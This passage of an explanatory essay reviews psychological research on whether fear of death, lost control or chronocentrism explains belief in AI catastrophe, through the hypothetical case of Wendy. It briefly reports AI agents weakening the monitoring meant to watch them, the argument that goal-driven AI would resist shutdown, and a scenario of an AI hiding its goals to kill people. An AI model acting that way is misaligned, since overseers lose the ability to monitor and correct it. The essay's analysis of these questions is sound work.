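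In *Quest for Significance as a Path to Peaceful Effortful Actions* (2025), Molinario, Elster and colleagues studied 870 people and found that those seeking significance were more likely to choose demanding peaceful actions than easy ones, especially if they thought society valued the demanding ones. According to Frisari's thesis, *Motivated by Significance* (2025), the same quest can lead people to support migrants or to oppose them, depending on the narratives around them. Kruglanski argues more generally, in *Pathways to dignity, constructive and destructive* (2025), that the mechanisms behind extremism also produce "humanity, enlightenment, and progress".

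Researchers have even applied the model to people facing an obvious danger. *The 3N Model and collective support for extreme measures to combat COVID-19* (2025) uses it to explain who supported drastic action against the pandemic, and argues that people's needs cannot explain this support without their narratives and networks. A wish to matter may have contributed to a person's support for a lockdown, but the virus was a real danger whatever that person's motives.

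Nearly all of this research measures what people would do for a cause, such as sacrificing themselves, volunteering, giving up a kidney or using violence. Hardly any of it measures how likely people think an event is, and people can act very differently on the same estimate, as Wendy and her brother Colin did.

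## Does fear of death make apocalyptic beliefs attractive?

Kruglanski and colleagues treat the fear of death as one part of the wish to matter. The anthropologist Ernest Becker instead thought that people want to matter because they know they will die. According to Simply Psychology's *Terror Management Theory*, Becker argued in *The Denial of Death* (1973) that the conflict between wanting to live and knowing that life will end could paralyse people with dread. They escape this dread through what he called "immortality projects".

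For Becker, a person becomes a hero by contributing to something that their culture values and that will outlast them, such as a nation or a body of knowledge. Scott (2019), in *Awareness and Athanasia*, describes three ways people have hoped to get round death. They may expect their soul to survive (literal immortality), hope that medicine will keep their body alive indefinitely, or hope to live on in what they leave behind (symbolic immortality). On this view, self-esteem is a sense of how well the project is going. Scott compares it to credits in an arcade, which people collect in the hope of earning a "continue". (Becker also had a theory about why people want enemies, which other psychologists have tested separately.)

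### How psychologists made Becker's idea testable

Becker's claim is hard to test by asking people about it, since anyone who is denying death may also deny doing so. In the 1980s the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed the claim into terror management theory, which experiments can test. If people's beliefs about the world protect them from the fear of death, reminding them of death should make them hold those beliefs more strongly. They should also become kinder to people who share the beliefs and harsher to people who attack them. Psychologists call the reminder "mortality salience" and the reaction "worldview defence".

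In a typical experiment, half the participants write about what will happen to them when they die and how the thought makes them feel. The other half answer the same questions about dental pain, which is unpleasant but doesn't usually bring death to mind. Everyone then does something dull for a few minutes. Scott's participants filled in a 60-item questionnaire about their mood and another about whether they were morning people. The delay matters because the theory's proponents think people push death out of their minds at first and start defending their worldview only later. Finally, the researchers measure this defence, often by asking participants for their opinion of somebody who has praised or insulted their country.

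*Evidence for Terror Management Theory II* (Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues, 1990) reports an early, much-cited version of the experiment, which had no separate delay task. The researchers asked 151 American students to write about either death or food, then gave them an interview to read about the United States that seemed to come from a political science journal. The interviewee praised the country in one version, criticized it in another, and called for its violent overthrow with help from foreign powers in a third.

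Students then rated how much they liked him on a scale from 3 to 27. Those who had written about food rated the patriot (14.4) and the revolutionary (13.6) almost equally. Those who had written about death gave the patriot 17.8 and the revolutionary 9.4. Whether they thought he was a Harvard professor with a Nobel Prize or the president of the American Communist Party did not affect how much they liked him. The students' moods did not explain the result either.

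That's a big change to get from a few minutes of writing. Scott describes an even bigger one from an earlier study, in which researchers reminded some judges of death. On average, those judges set penalties for a prostitute that were more than nine times as high as the ones other judges set.

### Why extinction is a puzzle for the theory

Suppose Wendy does not believe in an afterlife, but likes to think that her nieces will remember her and that some of the bridges whose paint she tested will still be standing in a century. *AI 2027* describes how AI could kill everyone, which would leave no nieces to remember her and nobody to cross the bridges. Extinction would take away her symbolic immortality as well as her life, so terror management theory seems to imply that she should reject the scenario, especially when she has been thinking about death.

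But preventing extinction would be the largest immortality project anyone could have. Everyone born afterwards would owe their life partly to the people who prevented it, and every other legacy would depend on theirs. Wendy can take on this project only if she believes the danger is real. The theory could therefore explain either her accepting the argument or her rejecting it, depending on whether she thinks she can help.

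This doesn't explain believers like Colin, who does nothing about the danger and so has no project to make up for the legacy he expects to lose. Even for Wendy, believing that she may be dead at 30 is a strange way to avoid thinking about death. She could have ignored the argument and looked for a legacy in something less frightening.

Scott and two colleagues asked 90 Canadian students how long Canada would last, on a scale from 0 to 10,000 years or more. Among students who identified strongly with Canada, those reminded of death expected it to last 2,382 years longer on average (Dolan, 2021, *New study sheds light on the interplay between belief in an afterlife*). If thinking about death makes people want their country to last for thousands of years, it should make them less willing to believe that humanity has only a decade left.

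The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the study with 116 students. After searching the data for a reason, they suspected that people who expect an afterlife have less need to believe their country will last forever. In four more studies, with 1,012 Americans altogether, the reminder lengthened estimates among people who identified strongly with the United States and did not firmly believe in an afterlife. These later studies make the result more credible, but the researchers arrived at it only after their original prediction had failed.

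### People who believe in a soul accept the end more easily

Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) studied belief in human extinction more directly in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*. They expected people who believe in an immortal soul to accept a scientific article predicting the end of humanity more readily than people who do not, because believers think they will live on after death. Levesque (2016) describes each of the five studies in *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios*.

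In the first study, people who believed in a soul were more willing than nonbelievers to accept what they read about the end of humanity. To test whether believers simply agree with whatever they read, the second study had 81 people also read a scientific article on an unrelated subject. Both groups accepted the unrelated article about equally, but believers were again more willing to accept the end of humanity.

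The third study, with 80 people, prompted some of them to think about symbolic immortality. This made believers in a soul *less* willing to accept the article, presumably because it drew their attention to the earthly legacy they would lose. The fourth study, with 144 people, compared thoughts of symbolic immortality with thoughts of death and of dental pain. Believers again resisted the article most after thinking about symbolic immortality. In the last study, 74 people read that the end would come in 50 to 200 years, late enough to spare their friends, children and grandchildren. The pattern was the same, so worry about loved ones probably does not explain it.

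These results count against the idea that fear of death makes secular people believe in AI doom. Someone who doesn't believe in a soul should find extinction harder to accept. Symbolic immortality, the kind a heroic role offers, made people more resistant to the prediction in all three studies that tested it. But the article told readers that humanity would end and gave them no part in preventing it, so Lifshin and colleagues tested the threat in Wendy's situation without the heroic role. The samples were also small, as in much of this research.

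Expecting extinction may also make defending one's culture less appealing. Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2025), in *Apocalypse Now*, showed people an apocalyptic, destructive or neutral video and reminded some of them of death. The apocalyptic video combined with the reminder brought death to mind most strongly but reduced worldview defence. *Apocalypse Now* suggests that people gain less from defending a culture if they have been thinking about the end of everyone who could carry it on. For terror management theory, then, extinction differs from one's own death in more than scale, because it also makes culture less effective as a defence against the fear of death.

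### What happened when other laboratories repeated the experiments

All of this assumes that reminders of death change people's attitudes. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019), 21 laboratories tested this on 2,220 participants by repeating a 1994 experiment by Greenberg's group. Klein and colleagues wanted to know whether a replication works better when the original researchers help to design it, but they could not find out because the effect did not appear with or without that help.

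Three supporters of the theory, Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, replied that Klein's team had departed from its preregistered plan, a public commitment to methods made before collecting data. This is a serious objection, since such a plan is meant to stop researchers from choosing the rules after seeing the results. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) tests how much the choice of rules matters by repeating the analysis under many different rules about whose data to include. It finds evidence against the effect in most cases, and its estimates range from 0.03 to 0.18 standard deviations. At the highest estimate, about 57% of people reminded of death would defend their worldview more strongly than the average person who had not been reminded, and at the lowest, 51% would. The dispute over the plan therefore affects whether the effect is small or almost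 zero, but either way it is much smaller than in the results of 1990.

*Not so terrifying after all?* (2023) reports another set of failed replications. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), *Registered Replication Report*, got results more favourable to the theory when they repeated an earlier study. They fixed their methods and analysis before collecting data from more than 3,400 students in 22 laboratories across 11 countries. They measured whether writing about death makes thoughts of death come to mind more easily, which is supposed to happen before worldview defence. They did not measure worldview defence itself. In one task, students completed fragments such as "COFF_ _", which could become "coffee" or "coffin".

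Writing about death had this effect, but it was small. On average, students who had written about death completed 0.17 more fragments with a death-related word, out of a possible six, than those who had written about dental pain. The effect of a delay also conflicted with the theory. According to the theory, people suppress thoughts of death at first, so those thoughts should be stronger after a delay. But among students who had written about death, those who read an article about a renovated hotel before the task produced 0.2 fewer death-related words than those who went straight to it.

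Rife and colleagues consider two ways to reconcile this with the failed replication in Many Labs 4. Writing about death may bring it to mind without making people defend their culture, just as writing about dentists would bring teeth to mind. Or the theory may be right, but the writing task may be too weak to trigger that defence. They began collecting data in spring 2020, when the pandemic may already have had both groups thinking about death.

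Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, analysed the whole literature, using between 643 and 825 studies depending on the analysis. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, so a simple average of published studies exaggerates the effect. Different statistical corrections for this bias gave different results. One put the effect between -0.20 and -0.03 standard deviations, slightly in the opposite direction to the one expected, while others still found a real effect in the expected direction. Chen and colleagues concluded that some of the studies had detected something real but that many individual findings were probably spurious. The average study had only about 28 people in each group, and they recommended 200.

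They also advised researchers planning replications to assume a correlation of 0.18 between the reminder and the response. This is fairly generous, since it equals about 0.37 standard deviations, twice the highest estimate in the Bayesian reanalysis of Many Labs 4. Even so, a reminder of death would account for about 3% of the variation in people's responses.

Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management*, a hostile commentary on the same data, argues that nearly all the positive results could be false positives. The exceptions are 15 studies whose results are too strong to explain by chance or selective reporting, though errors or fraud could have produced them. Readers can doubt that fear of death has much influence on people's opinions without accepting so strong a conclusion.

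### Death reminders and attitudes to AI

No experiment seems to have tested whether thinking about death makes people expect an AI catastrophe. In the closest one, *Going under Dr. Robot's knife* (2024), 196 people responded to an autonomous robot surgeon that looked either more or less human. Without a reminder of death, they trusted the humanlike robot more. The reminder raised their trust in the less humanlike one to about the same level and made them more willing to let it operate on them. Perhaps people thinking about death are keener on anything that might save their lives.

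In a 2018 study that Scott describes, reminders of death made people without a strong belief in an afterlife more favourable to technology that would extend life indefinitely. If that result holds up, fear of death may lead people to hope for a superintelligent AI that cures ageing more than it leads them to expect one that kills everybody. In *What AI Has To Do With Death*, buddhismai points out that safety advocates warn that we will die if we develop powerful AI, while its keenest supporters warn that we will die without it. Fear of death cannot explain why someone chose one side if it fits both equally well.

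Finding that AI doomers think about death more than other people do would be weak evidence that fear of death drew them to the belief, since anyone who expects to be killed within ten years has an obvious reason to think about death.

A death-anxiety explanation of belief in AI catastrophe currently deserves very little weight, because the general effect is small if it exists, and the studies closest to the subject suggest that secular people resist predictions of extinction. Becker's idea, though also untested here, more plausibly explains why some people who already believe in the danger devote their lives to it, since a person who expects extinction has few other ways to leave a legacy.

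Researchers could test both possibilities by adding a reminder of death to the experiment proposed earlier, in which only some readers are offered a role in preventing the catastrophe. Participants would all be people who do not believe in an afterlife, and each would first write about either death or dental pain. With four groups of at least 200, the study would be far larger than most in this field. If Becker's account explains belief, the reminder of death should raise estimates of the danger mainly among people offered a role. If it explains only devotion, the reminder should make those people more willing to change careers without changing their estimates.

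## Is a powerful enemy easier to accept than chance?

According to Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy*, Becker argued in *Angel in Armor* (1969) that people ease their anxiety about misfortunes they can't control by directing it at one powerful enemy. Illness, recessions and accidents can ruin a life, and often nobody intends them or can prevent them. People can study an enemy and perhaps defeat it, which they can't do with bad luck.

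The idea of AI catastrophe may appeal to people for this reason if they picture a superintelligent AI plotting against humanity. But a catastrophe could also happen without a plot. Companies might increasingly hand decisions to AI systems because their competitors were doing so, regulators might fall behind, and people might eventually be unable to take back control. If Becker was right, people who feel helpless should prefer the story with an enemy.

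### How people make up for a lack of control

Psychologists have tested Becker's idea alongside compensatory control theory. Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023) explain that people's sense of control over their lives rests on a belief that the world is orderly. Feeling powerless also threatens that belief, so people look for order elsewhere. Landau, Kay and Whitson (2015), in *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*, describe four ways people do this: they can try to strengthen their belief in their own abilities, side with a powerful system that seems to act for them, look for clear links between actions and results, or seek simple, clear explanations of the world in general.

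God or a competent government can serve as the powerful system. An enemy doesn't act on anyone's behalf, so it can't fill that role, but it can still make events seem less random. Someone who loses a job at a paint company may find it easier to blame a scheming colleague than a fall in demand for paint.

### Four studies of enemies

Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild tested this in four studies in *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (2010). In the first, they reminded people of dangers in the outside world and measured how much influence they thought a personal enemy had. After the reminder, people who generally felt little control over their lives saw the enemy as more influential, but people who generally felt in control did not.

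The second study took place during the 2008 presidential campaign. Some University of Kansas undergraduates considered whether they had control over important matters, such as catching a disease or finding a job, while others considered trivial ones, such as how much television they watched. The students who had thought about disease and jobs believed more strongly that their preferred candidate's opponents were manipulating voting machines to steal the election.

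In the third study, some students read that the government could handle the recession and that better policing was reducing crime. The rest read that the government was incompetent and crime was rising. They all then judged whether a friend, an enemy or chance was the most likely cause of various imaginary events. Those who read about the incompetent government were more likely to blame an enemy for the bad events. Daniel Sullivan told Pacific Standard that when society seemed orderly, people were more likely to respond to a loss of personal control by trusting the government instead. He therefore suggested that health insurance and reliable policing might reduce the need for enemies.

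The fourth study matters most here because it tested whether thinking about an enemy makes people feel better. After a threat to their sense of control, people who thought about an enemy whose power was ambiguous saw less risk in the outside world and felt more in control of their own lives. In the other three studies, people exaggerated an enemy's influence, but the results don't show that they benefited from doing so.

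These four positive results are less secure than they might seem. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, calculated how likely earlier experiments were to detect an effect of average size for psychology research. For the work by Sullivan and colleagues, the chance was 18%. A positive result from an experiment this small is more likely to be a fluke or an exaggeration than one from a large experiment.

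### What the theory predicts about AI

Suppose that after her rejections from doctoral programmes, Wendy feels that nothing she does makes much difference. She reads one account in which a superintelligent AI hides its goals until it can kill everyone, and another in which competition and careless institutions gradually leave people with no control. If the theory is right, feeling powerless should make her favour the first account more than she would have before the rejections. Accepting it should also calm her, perhaps by making her other worries seem smaller.

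A superintelligence may not make a satisfying enemy. The students in Kansas could hope to beat their political opponents at an election, but someone certain that a superintelligent AI would win has an opponent they cannot fight. The AI also doesn't exist yet, so Wendy can't blame it for her rejections.

An enemy may be useful partly because people can be angry at it. In *Could two negative emotions be a positive?*, Motro and Sullivan propose that when a threat makes people anxious, anger at an enemy affects how much control they feel they have. It is much easier to be angry with the people trying to build a dangerous machine than with a machine that doesn't exist yet. The theory might therefore explain the appeal of stories about reckless executives better than that of stories about a scheming AI.

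### What larger experiments found

In 2008, in the best-known experiment on compensatory control, Aaron Kay and colleagues asked people to recall a pleasant event that they had either controlled completely or not controlled at all. Those who recalled an event outside their control then believed more strongly in a God who controls what happens in the world. They did not believe more strongly in God as a creator, which suggested that they wanted somebody to be in charge. Each group had only nine people.

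Kay later joined a much larger replication of the experiment. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, tested 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, after reviewers had approved their methods and analysis. On a seven-point scale of belief in a controlling God, Dutch participants who recalled an event outside their control averaged 2.55, against 2.76 for the others. The American averages were 3.37 and 3.20. The Dutch results were about five times as likely if recalling the event had no effect as if it had one, and the American results about eleven times as likely.

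A defender of the theory can reply that the exercise did not make participants feel powerless. They agreed that they had not controlled the events they described, but they felt just as much in control of their lives as everyone else. One had written about a neighbour who secretly paid for dinner, which is not a threatening event. This defence is reasonable, but it also casts doubt on earlier studies that reported success with the same exercise.

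The defence is weaker against the first of six experiments by Stojanov and colleagues, in which the exercise did lower people's sense of control. Participants who wrote about a situation they could not control scored 2.64 on a four-point scale of control over their lives, while those who wrote about the previous night's dinner scored 2.96. The first group was still no more inclined to believe in conspiracies and, if anything, was slightly less inclined.

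Another of the six is closer to the question about AI. Stojanov and colleagues used seven pairs of conspiracy theories that people had rated about equally believable. One theory in each pair involved somebody seeking control (for example, that Russia started the hippie movement to weaken American values), and the other did not (for example, that Osama bin Laden died before the attacks of 11 September 2001). If powerless people want somebody to be in charge, remembering a lack of control should have increased belief in the first kind. It did not increase belief in either kind among the 281 participants.

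The last experiment, with 501 participants, tested again whether a competent government removes the need for an enemy. Participants read about either the well-managed response to Hurricane Irma or the disastrous response to Hurricane Katrina. Remembering a lack of control did not increase conspiracy belief in either case, so the result does not support Sullivan's suggestion that people turn to enemies when the government fails them.

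Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, combined the available published and unpublished experiments. The average effect of lacking control on conspiracy belief was -0.05 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted effect appeared more often when researchers asked about particular conspiracy theories than when they asked about conspiracies in general. Since "a superintelligent AI will deceive its makers" is a particular claim, an effect on belief in AI doom is possible, but there is little reason to expect one.

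### Why surveys still find a link

Even in experiments where changing people's sense of control did not change their beliefs, those who felt less control to begin with often believed more strongly in conspiracies or a controlling God. In the first two experiments by Stojanov and colleagues, sense of control correlated with conspiracy belief at -0.24 and -0.22. Hoogeveen and colleagues found a weaker negative correlation between sense of control and belief in a controlling God, but only among the American participants. They suggest that the Dutch, who are less religious and have a stronger welfare state, may look to the government or science for order.

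The difference may arise because years of powerlessness affect people in ways that five minutes of writing cannot. *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2022) offers some support for this from real disasters. Tornado victims became more likely to believe conspiracy theories about the weather, and changes in their sense of control predicted changes in those beliefs. The effect had weakened three months after the tornado season. But tornadoes also frighten people and destroy their homes, so the loss of control may not be what changed their beliefs.

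If the tornado result holds for other subjects, losing control may make people readier to accept a belief only when the loss is connected with that belief. A translator whose clients have all switched to AI might then be readier to believe in a scheming AI than Wendy, whose troubles have nothing to do with AI. But the translator has also seen up close what AI can do, and might worry more for that reason.

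Anxiety, stress or low self-esteem could also make people both feel powerless and believe in conspiracies, without the feeling causing the belief or the reverse. An experiment that changes only people's sense of control would then find no effect on conspiracy belief. This matters for AI because Hedrih reported that more neurotic people were more pessimistic about it.

The belief may also cause the powerlessness. Someone who thinks God plans everything has less left to decide. Stojanov and colleagues cite an experiment in which reading conspiracy theories about vaccines made people feel more powerless. Someone who concludes that a few companies may get everyone killed likewise has a good reason to feel less in control.

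Across the studies they combined, Biddlestone and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 between personal control and belief in conspiracies, which was not statistically significant. But people who felt they had little control over politics and society were considerably more likely to believe in conspiracies. If a lack of control does draw people to believe in AI doom, the feeling that nobody can restrain the AI companies may matter more than a disappointing career.

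### Whether naming an enemy helps

Recent experiments on populism test the other half of the theory, that blaming a powerful opponent makes people feel more in control. In *The Control Motivation Function of Populist Attitudes* (2025), Hoppe, Fritsche and Pauen had 733 people in three experiments argue against raising Germany's retirement age to 75. Some had to argue that a corrupt elite was ignoring the will of the people, and others that their view was one opinion among many.

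In the second experiment, with 211 people, those who argued against the elite scored 4.87 on a seven-point scale of control, compared with 4.68 for the others. The first experiment had a similar result. Both differences were statistically significant only after Hoppe and colleagues adjusted for how comfortable people felt with their arguments, which they had not originally planned to do. Even then, the second experiment found no difference in how much control people felt over their lives in general.

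In the third experiment, the researchers also reminded some of the 396 participants of an event they had not controlled. These participants' overall scores were almost the same whether they had argued against the elite (5.01) or not (5.04). Compensatory control theory implies that an enemy should help these people most. Populist arguments did make participants feel that their own slogans would have more influence, but Hoppe and colleagues attribute the benefit to feeling part of a group that can act. If they are right, Wendy might feel less helpless after joining a campaign about AI, whether or not the campaign had a villain.

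Predicting the future may give people a sense of control without any enemy. *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition* (Greenaway, Louis and Hornsey, 2013) reports that people who lost a sense of control believed more strongly that the future can be foreseen, and that this belief made them feel more in control. A detailed forecast such as *AI 2027* might offer a little of the same reassurance, since it describes what will happen and when. A forecast of gradual decline with no scheming AI could be just as reassuring. But these experiments, like the others, used brief exercises to change how much control people felt, so their results need the same caution.

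### Goals without malice

People who worry about AI often describe it as an agent with plans. A simpler explanation for this is that companies are trying to build AI systems that pursue goals over long periods with little supervision, and they call these products "agents". The argument that such a system would resist being switched off is based on its goals and doesn't depend on anyone feeling powerless. OpenAI also disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them, which is direct evidence of troubling behaviour.

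The belief that an AI agent is pursuing a goal differs in an important way from the conspiracy theories in the experiments, because engineers did train the agent to pursue goals. A person who holds this belief may be wrong about what the goal is or how capable the system will become, but a person who thinks that somebody planned a tornado has seen an intention where there was none.

The technical argument does not involve AI hating anybody, though. The AI in *AI 2027* kills people because they are in its way, much as a construction company destroys an ants' nest. Someone who imagines an AI that wants revenge or enjoys cruelty has added to the argument, and a wish for an enemy or the influence of science fiction might be part of the reason.

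Researchers could use this difference to separate the two explanations. They could ask people to judge the likelihood of three catastrophes that kill the same number of people, one caused by a malicious AI, one by an indifferent AI that pursues its own goal, and one by a series of accidents and bad decisions. Participants could be winners and losers of a lottery for public housing, since the losers have less control over where they live and differ from the winners only by luck. If losing made people think the malicious AI more likely but not the other two, that would support Becker. If people who understood the technical argument thought the indifferent AI most likely whether they had won or lost, the argument would be the better explanation.

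## Why do people think their own time is the turning point of history?

If AI is likely to kill everyone within ten years, people alive today are living at the most important moment in history. Critics are suspicious of this belief because it is flattering and because people in many other periods have believed the same of their own time. Bellemare's *Chronocentrism* quotes the science writer Tom Standage, who defines this habit as "the egotism that one's own generation is poised on the very cusp of history".

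### Earlier turning points

*Are we living at the hinge of history?*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2020), gives an early example from the third century BC, when the statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states quickly because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". About three centuries later, the apostle Paul wrote to Christians in Corinth that the ends of the ages had come upon them. In the 1780s John Adams, later US president, wrote that America's new institutions would last for thousands of years, and that if they started out wrong, only an accident could put them right. In 1992 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that history was heading for capitalist liberal democracy and would end there.

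These people were right that something important was happening, even if it was not the most important thing that would ever happen. Li Si's king did unify China, Paul's letters became scripture for a religion that now has about two billion followers, and Americans still live under the constitution of Adams's time. The importance of these events may also be why we still have their words, since few people remember the advisers of kings who lost.

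Ordinary people also give their own times a lot of weight. Liu (2009) describes a study in which people from six Asian and six Western samples named the most important events and people in world history. More than two thirds of their answers came from the past 100 years. Some of this weight is justified, because the past century included two world wars and a large share of all the people who have ever lived. But people also favour their own youth. Rubin, Rahhal and Poon (1998), in *Things learned in early adulthood are remembered best*, found that older adults tend to think the most important world events happened when they were between 10 and 30.

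People expect even a newborn to be young when the most important public event of its lifetime happens. According to The New Republic, the psychologists Jonathan Koppel and Dorthe Berntsen asked 200 American adults to imagine a baby and guess how old it would be at that event. About 80% chose an age between 11 and 30, a range that covers only about a quarter of a normal lifespan. Wendy was 24 when she read *AI 2027*, so her age may have made her more inclined to think that history was reaching its climax.

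Other biases should make people *less* likely to expect a turning point. Bellemare (2013) connects chronocentrism with a study of more than 19,000 people, who thought they had changed a lot in the past but would change little in the future. If people think about society in the same way, they should expect the world to stay roughly as it is. Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) similarly argues, in discussing AI, that most of us have never lived through radical change and cannot really imagine it.

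### Recognising history as it happens

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that even someone who knew everything about the present could not tell which events later historians would find important, because that depends on what happens next. Risi, Sharma and colleagues tested this in *Predicting history* (2019) with 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official record of American foreign policy.

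The researchers scored each cable for how important it had seemed at the time, based on signs such as its secrecy and whether it was meant for the president. They then checked how well the score predicted the historians' choices. For 1979, the score marked 770 cables as historic, and the historians had chosen 17 of those. The historians had also chosen 151 cables that the score missed.

The diplomats' judgement was still far better than guessing. A cable the historians chose was about 43 times as likely to have a high score as one they left out. But there were so many unimportant cables that, even with a low rate of false alarms, about 98% of the cables that seemed historic did not make it into the record.

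A computer model that also used the text of the cables did better, with 27 correct choices out of 200. Of its 173 errors, 83 may not have been real errors, since they concerned the same subjects as cables the historians chose. It still missed most of the historic cables, including one about a policy against hiring gay people, which it ranked near the bottom. That cable looked like routine administration in the 1970s but now looks like part of the history of gay rights.

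This is good evidence that people call too many things historic, but picking one cable out of thousands is harder than noticing a revolution. Of the ten cables with the highest scores, eight concerned the most important events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution. But those scores reflect what diplomats thought once events were under way, and predicting the events may be harder. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, used cables from the same decade to challenge the assumption that warning signs always precede surprises like the revolution in Iran.

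### What it means to live at the hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought new technology had given people the power to destroy themselves, and the danger would fall once they had spread to other planets. If they survived the next few centuries, in his view, their descendants might flourish for billions of years. Parfit first published a version of this opinion in his forties and was still defending it in his seventies, so youth does not explain it.

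MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, wanted a version of the claim that would help people decide when to donate their money. At a real return of 5% a year, an investment grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Someone who cares as much about people in the distant future as about people today therefore has a reason to invest the money and let a later generation spend it, unless the present offers unusually good opportunities to use it.

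MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a fixed amount of resources then, rather than investing them. This depends on knowledge as well as opportunity, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future, but had no way of knowing it, was not influential in this sense. Under this definition, the hinge-of-history claim is that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

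This claim is bolder than Parfit's, because it is about people alive now rather than the next few centuries. It is also closer to the heroic role in the purpose hypothesis, because people like Wendy have an exceptional chance to help in a century that is influential in MacAskill's sense, whereas they might have nothing to do in one that is only important.

### How much evidence the claim needs

MacAskill's first argument against the claim is that it is very unlikely before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose civilisation will last 10,000 centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential. The probability that ours is the one starts at 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds by how much likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To reach 10%, the evidence therefore has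 to be 9,999 ÷ 9, or about 1,100, times likelier if ours is the most influential century than if it is not.

That standard is hard to meet. By MacAskill's figures, a good medical trial with a barely significant result multiplies the odds of the hypothesis being tested by about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". When he wrote, the case for expecting an AI catastrophe consisted mostly of informal arguments, and he doubted that such arguments could be stronger evidence than a good trial.

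MacAskill also thinks the claim is "fishy". Any order of cards in a shuffled pack is extremely unlikely, but if the cards came out in perfect order, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. Likewise, if we conclude that we are among the most influential people ever, a mistake in our reasoning may be the more likely explanation. We see the present more vividly than the past or future, and people who want more work on extinction risk, among whom MacAskill includes himself, have a motive to find the danger large.

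The same calculation can include earlier turning points. MacAskill's blog post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) supposes that people in only one of the last hundred centuries would have had evidence that seemed strong that they lived at the hinge of history. Such evidence would then appear in about 1% of ordinary centuries, so seeing it multiplies the odds by at most 100. In the example with 10,000 centuries, that raises the probability to about 1%. If Li Si, Paul, Adams and Fukuyama all had evidence that seemed equally strong, the factor falls to 25 and the probability to about 0.25%. MacAskill's own estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, though he admitted these numbers felt made up.

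### Objections to the low starting point

The philosopher Toby Ord replied under the post that early centuries should start with a higher probability of being the turning point than later ones. Extinction can happen only once, and so can an event that permanently fixes the world's values. If either happens early, it leaves nothing to be decided in later centuries.

Ord suggested starting from Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, if something has not happened in *n* periods, the chance that it will happen in the next is 1 in *n* + 2. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event in this one would be about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to measure history in lives rather than years, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20, because roughly a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now.

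| Starting assumption | Starting probability | How many times likelier the evidence must be to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A million centuries, all equally likely | 1 in 1,000,000 | 111,000 |
| 10,000 centuries, all equally likely | 1 in 10,000 | 1,100 |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 220 |
| Laplace's rule, counting people | 1 in 20 | 2 |

MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for other extremes. The first person would have had to think there was a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if billions more were to be born. The rule also gives different answers depending on whether we start counting from the first humans or the first mammals. Ord replied that he would not use it for strength, because a strong person does not prevent a stronger one from being born later, whereas extinction does prevent later turning points. But he conceded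 that his rule implies that the decisive event would almost certainly have happened already.

Ord seems right that early centuries deserve more weight, but neither philosopher convincingly shows how much more. Reasonable choices change the evidence required from a factor of 1,100 to a factor of 2, so the calculation cannot show that it is irrational to believe we live at the hinge of history.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity will survive for a very long time, whereas Parfit thought the present was important because humanity might not. Mogensen shows that even a modest chance of early extinction greatly raises the starting probability that this century is the most influential one left. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that 10,000 centuries remain, including this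 one. If this century is the last, it is automatically the most influential one left, so the probability is at least 10%, however long humanity might otherwise last.

This exposes a weakness in the argument, but it does not show that the danger is high, because the 10% chance of extinction was an assumption. That figure still needs support from evidence about AI, pandemics or nuclear weapons.

Much of what seems suspicious about the claim may also come from how early we live. In *The "most important century" blog post series* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, points out that if people eventually fill the galaxy, we are among the first of a staggering number, even if the expansion begins 100,000 years from now. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, as in one of MacAskill's examples, a random person would have a one in ten trillion chance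 of being among the first 100 billion, as we are. If we accept that coincidence, we should be less surprised that early people have unusual influence. Some philosophers conclude instead that we are not early, either because humanity will soon die out or because we live in a computer simulation.

### Whether later people will have more influence

In his second argument, which does not depend on a starting probability, MacAskill asks whether we would want a well-educated European in 1600 to spend money on improving the distant future or to leave it to us. Educated Europeans then believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They also thought slavery was natural and knew nothing about most of the dangers that could end civilisation. We would use the money better, and since knowledge is still growing, people in 2400 should use it better than we would.

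This is a good reason to doubt that we are the most influential people ever, provided that there are people in 2400. Mogensen adds that we can't tell from the trend whether to spend or invest. If the good we can do by spending has risen over time and always equalled the good we can do by investing, MacAskill's trend would be real but would give nobody a reason to wait.

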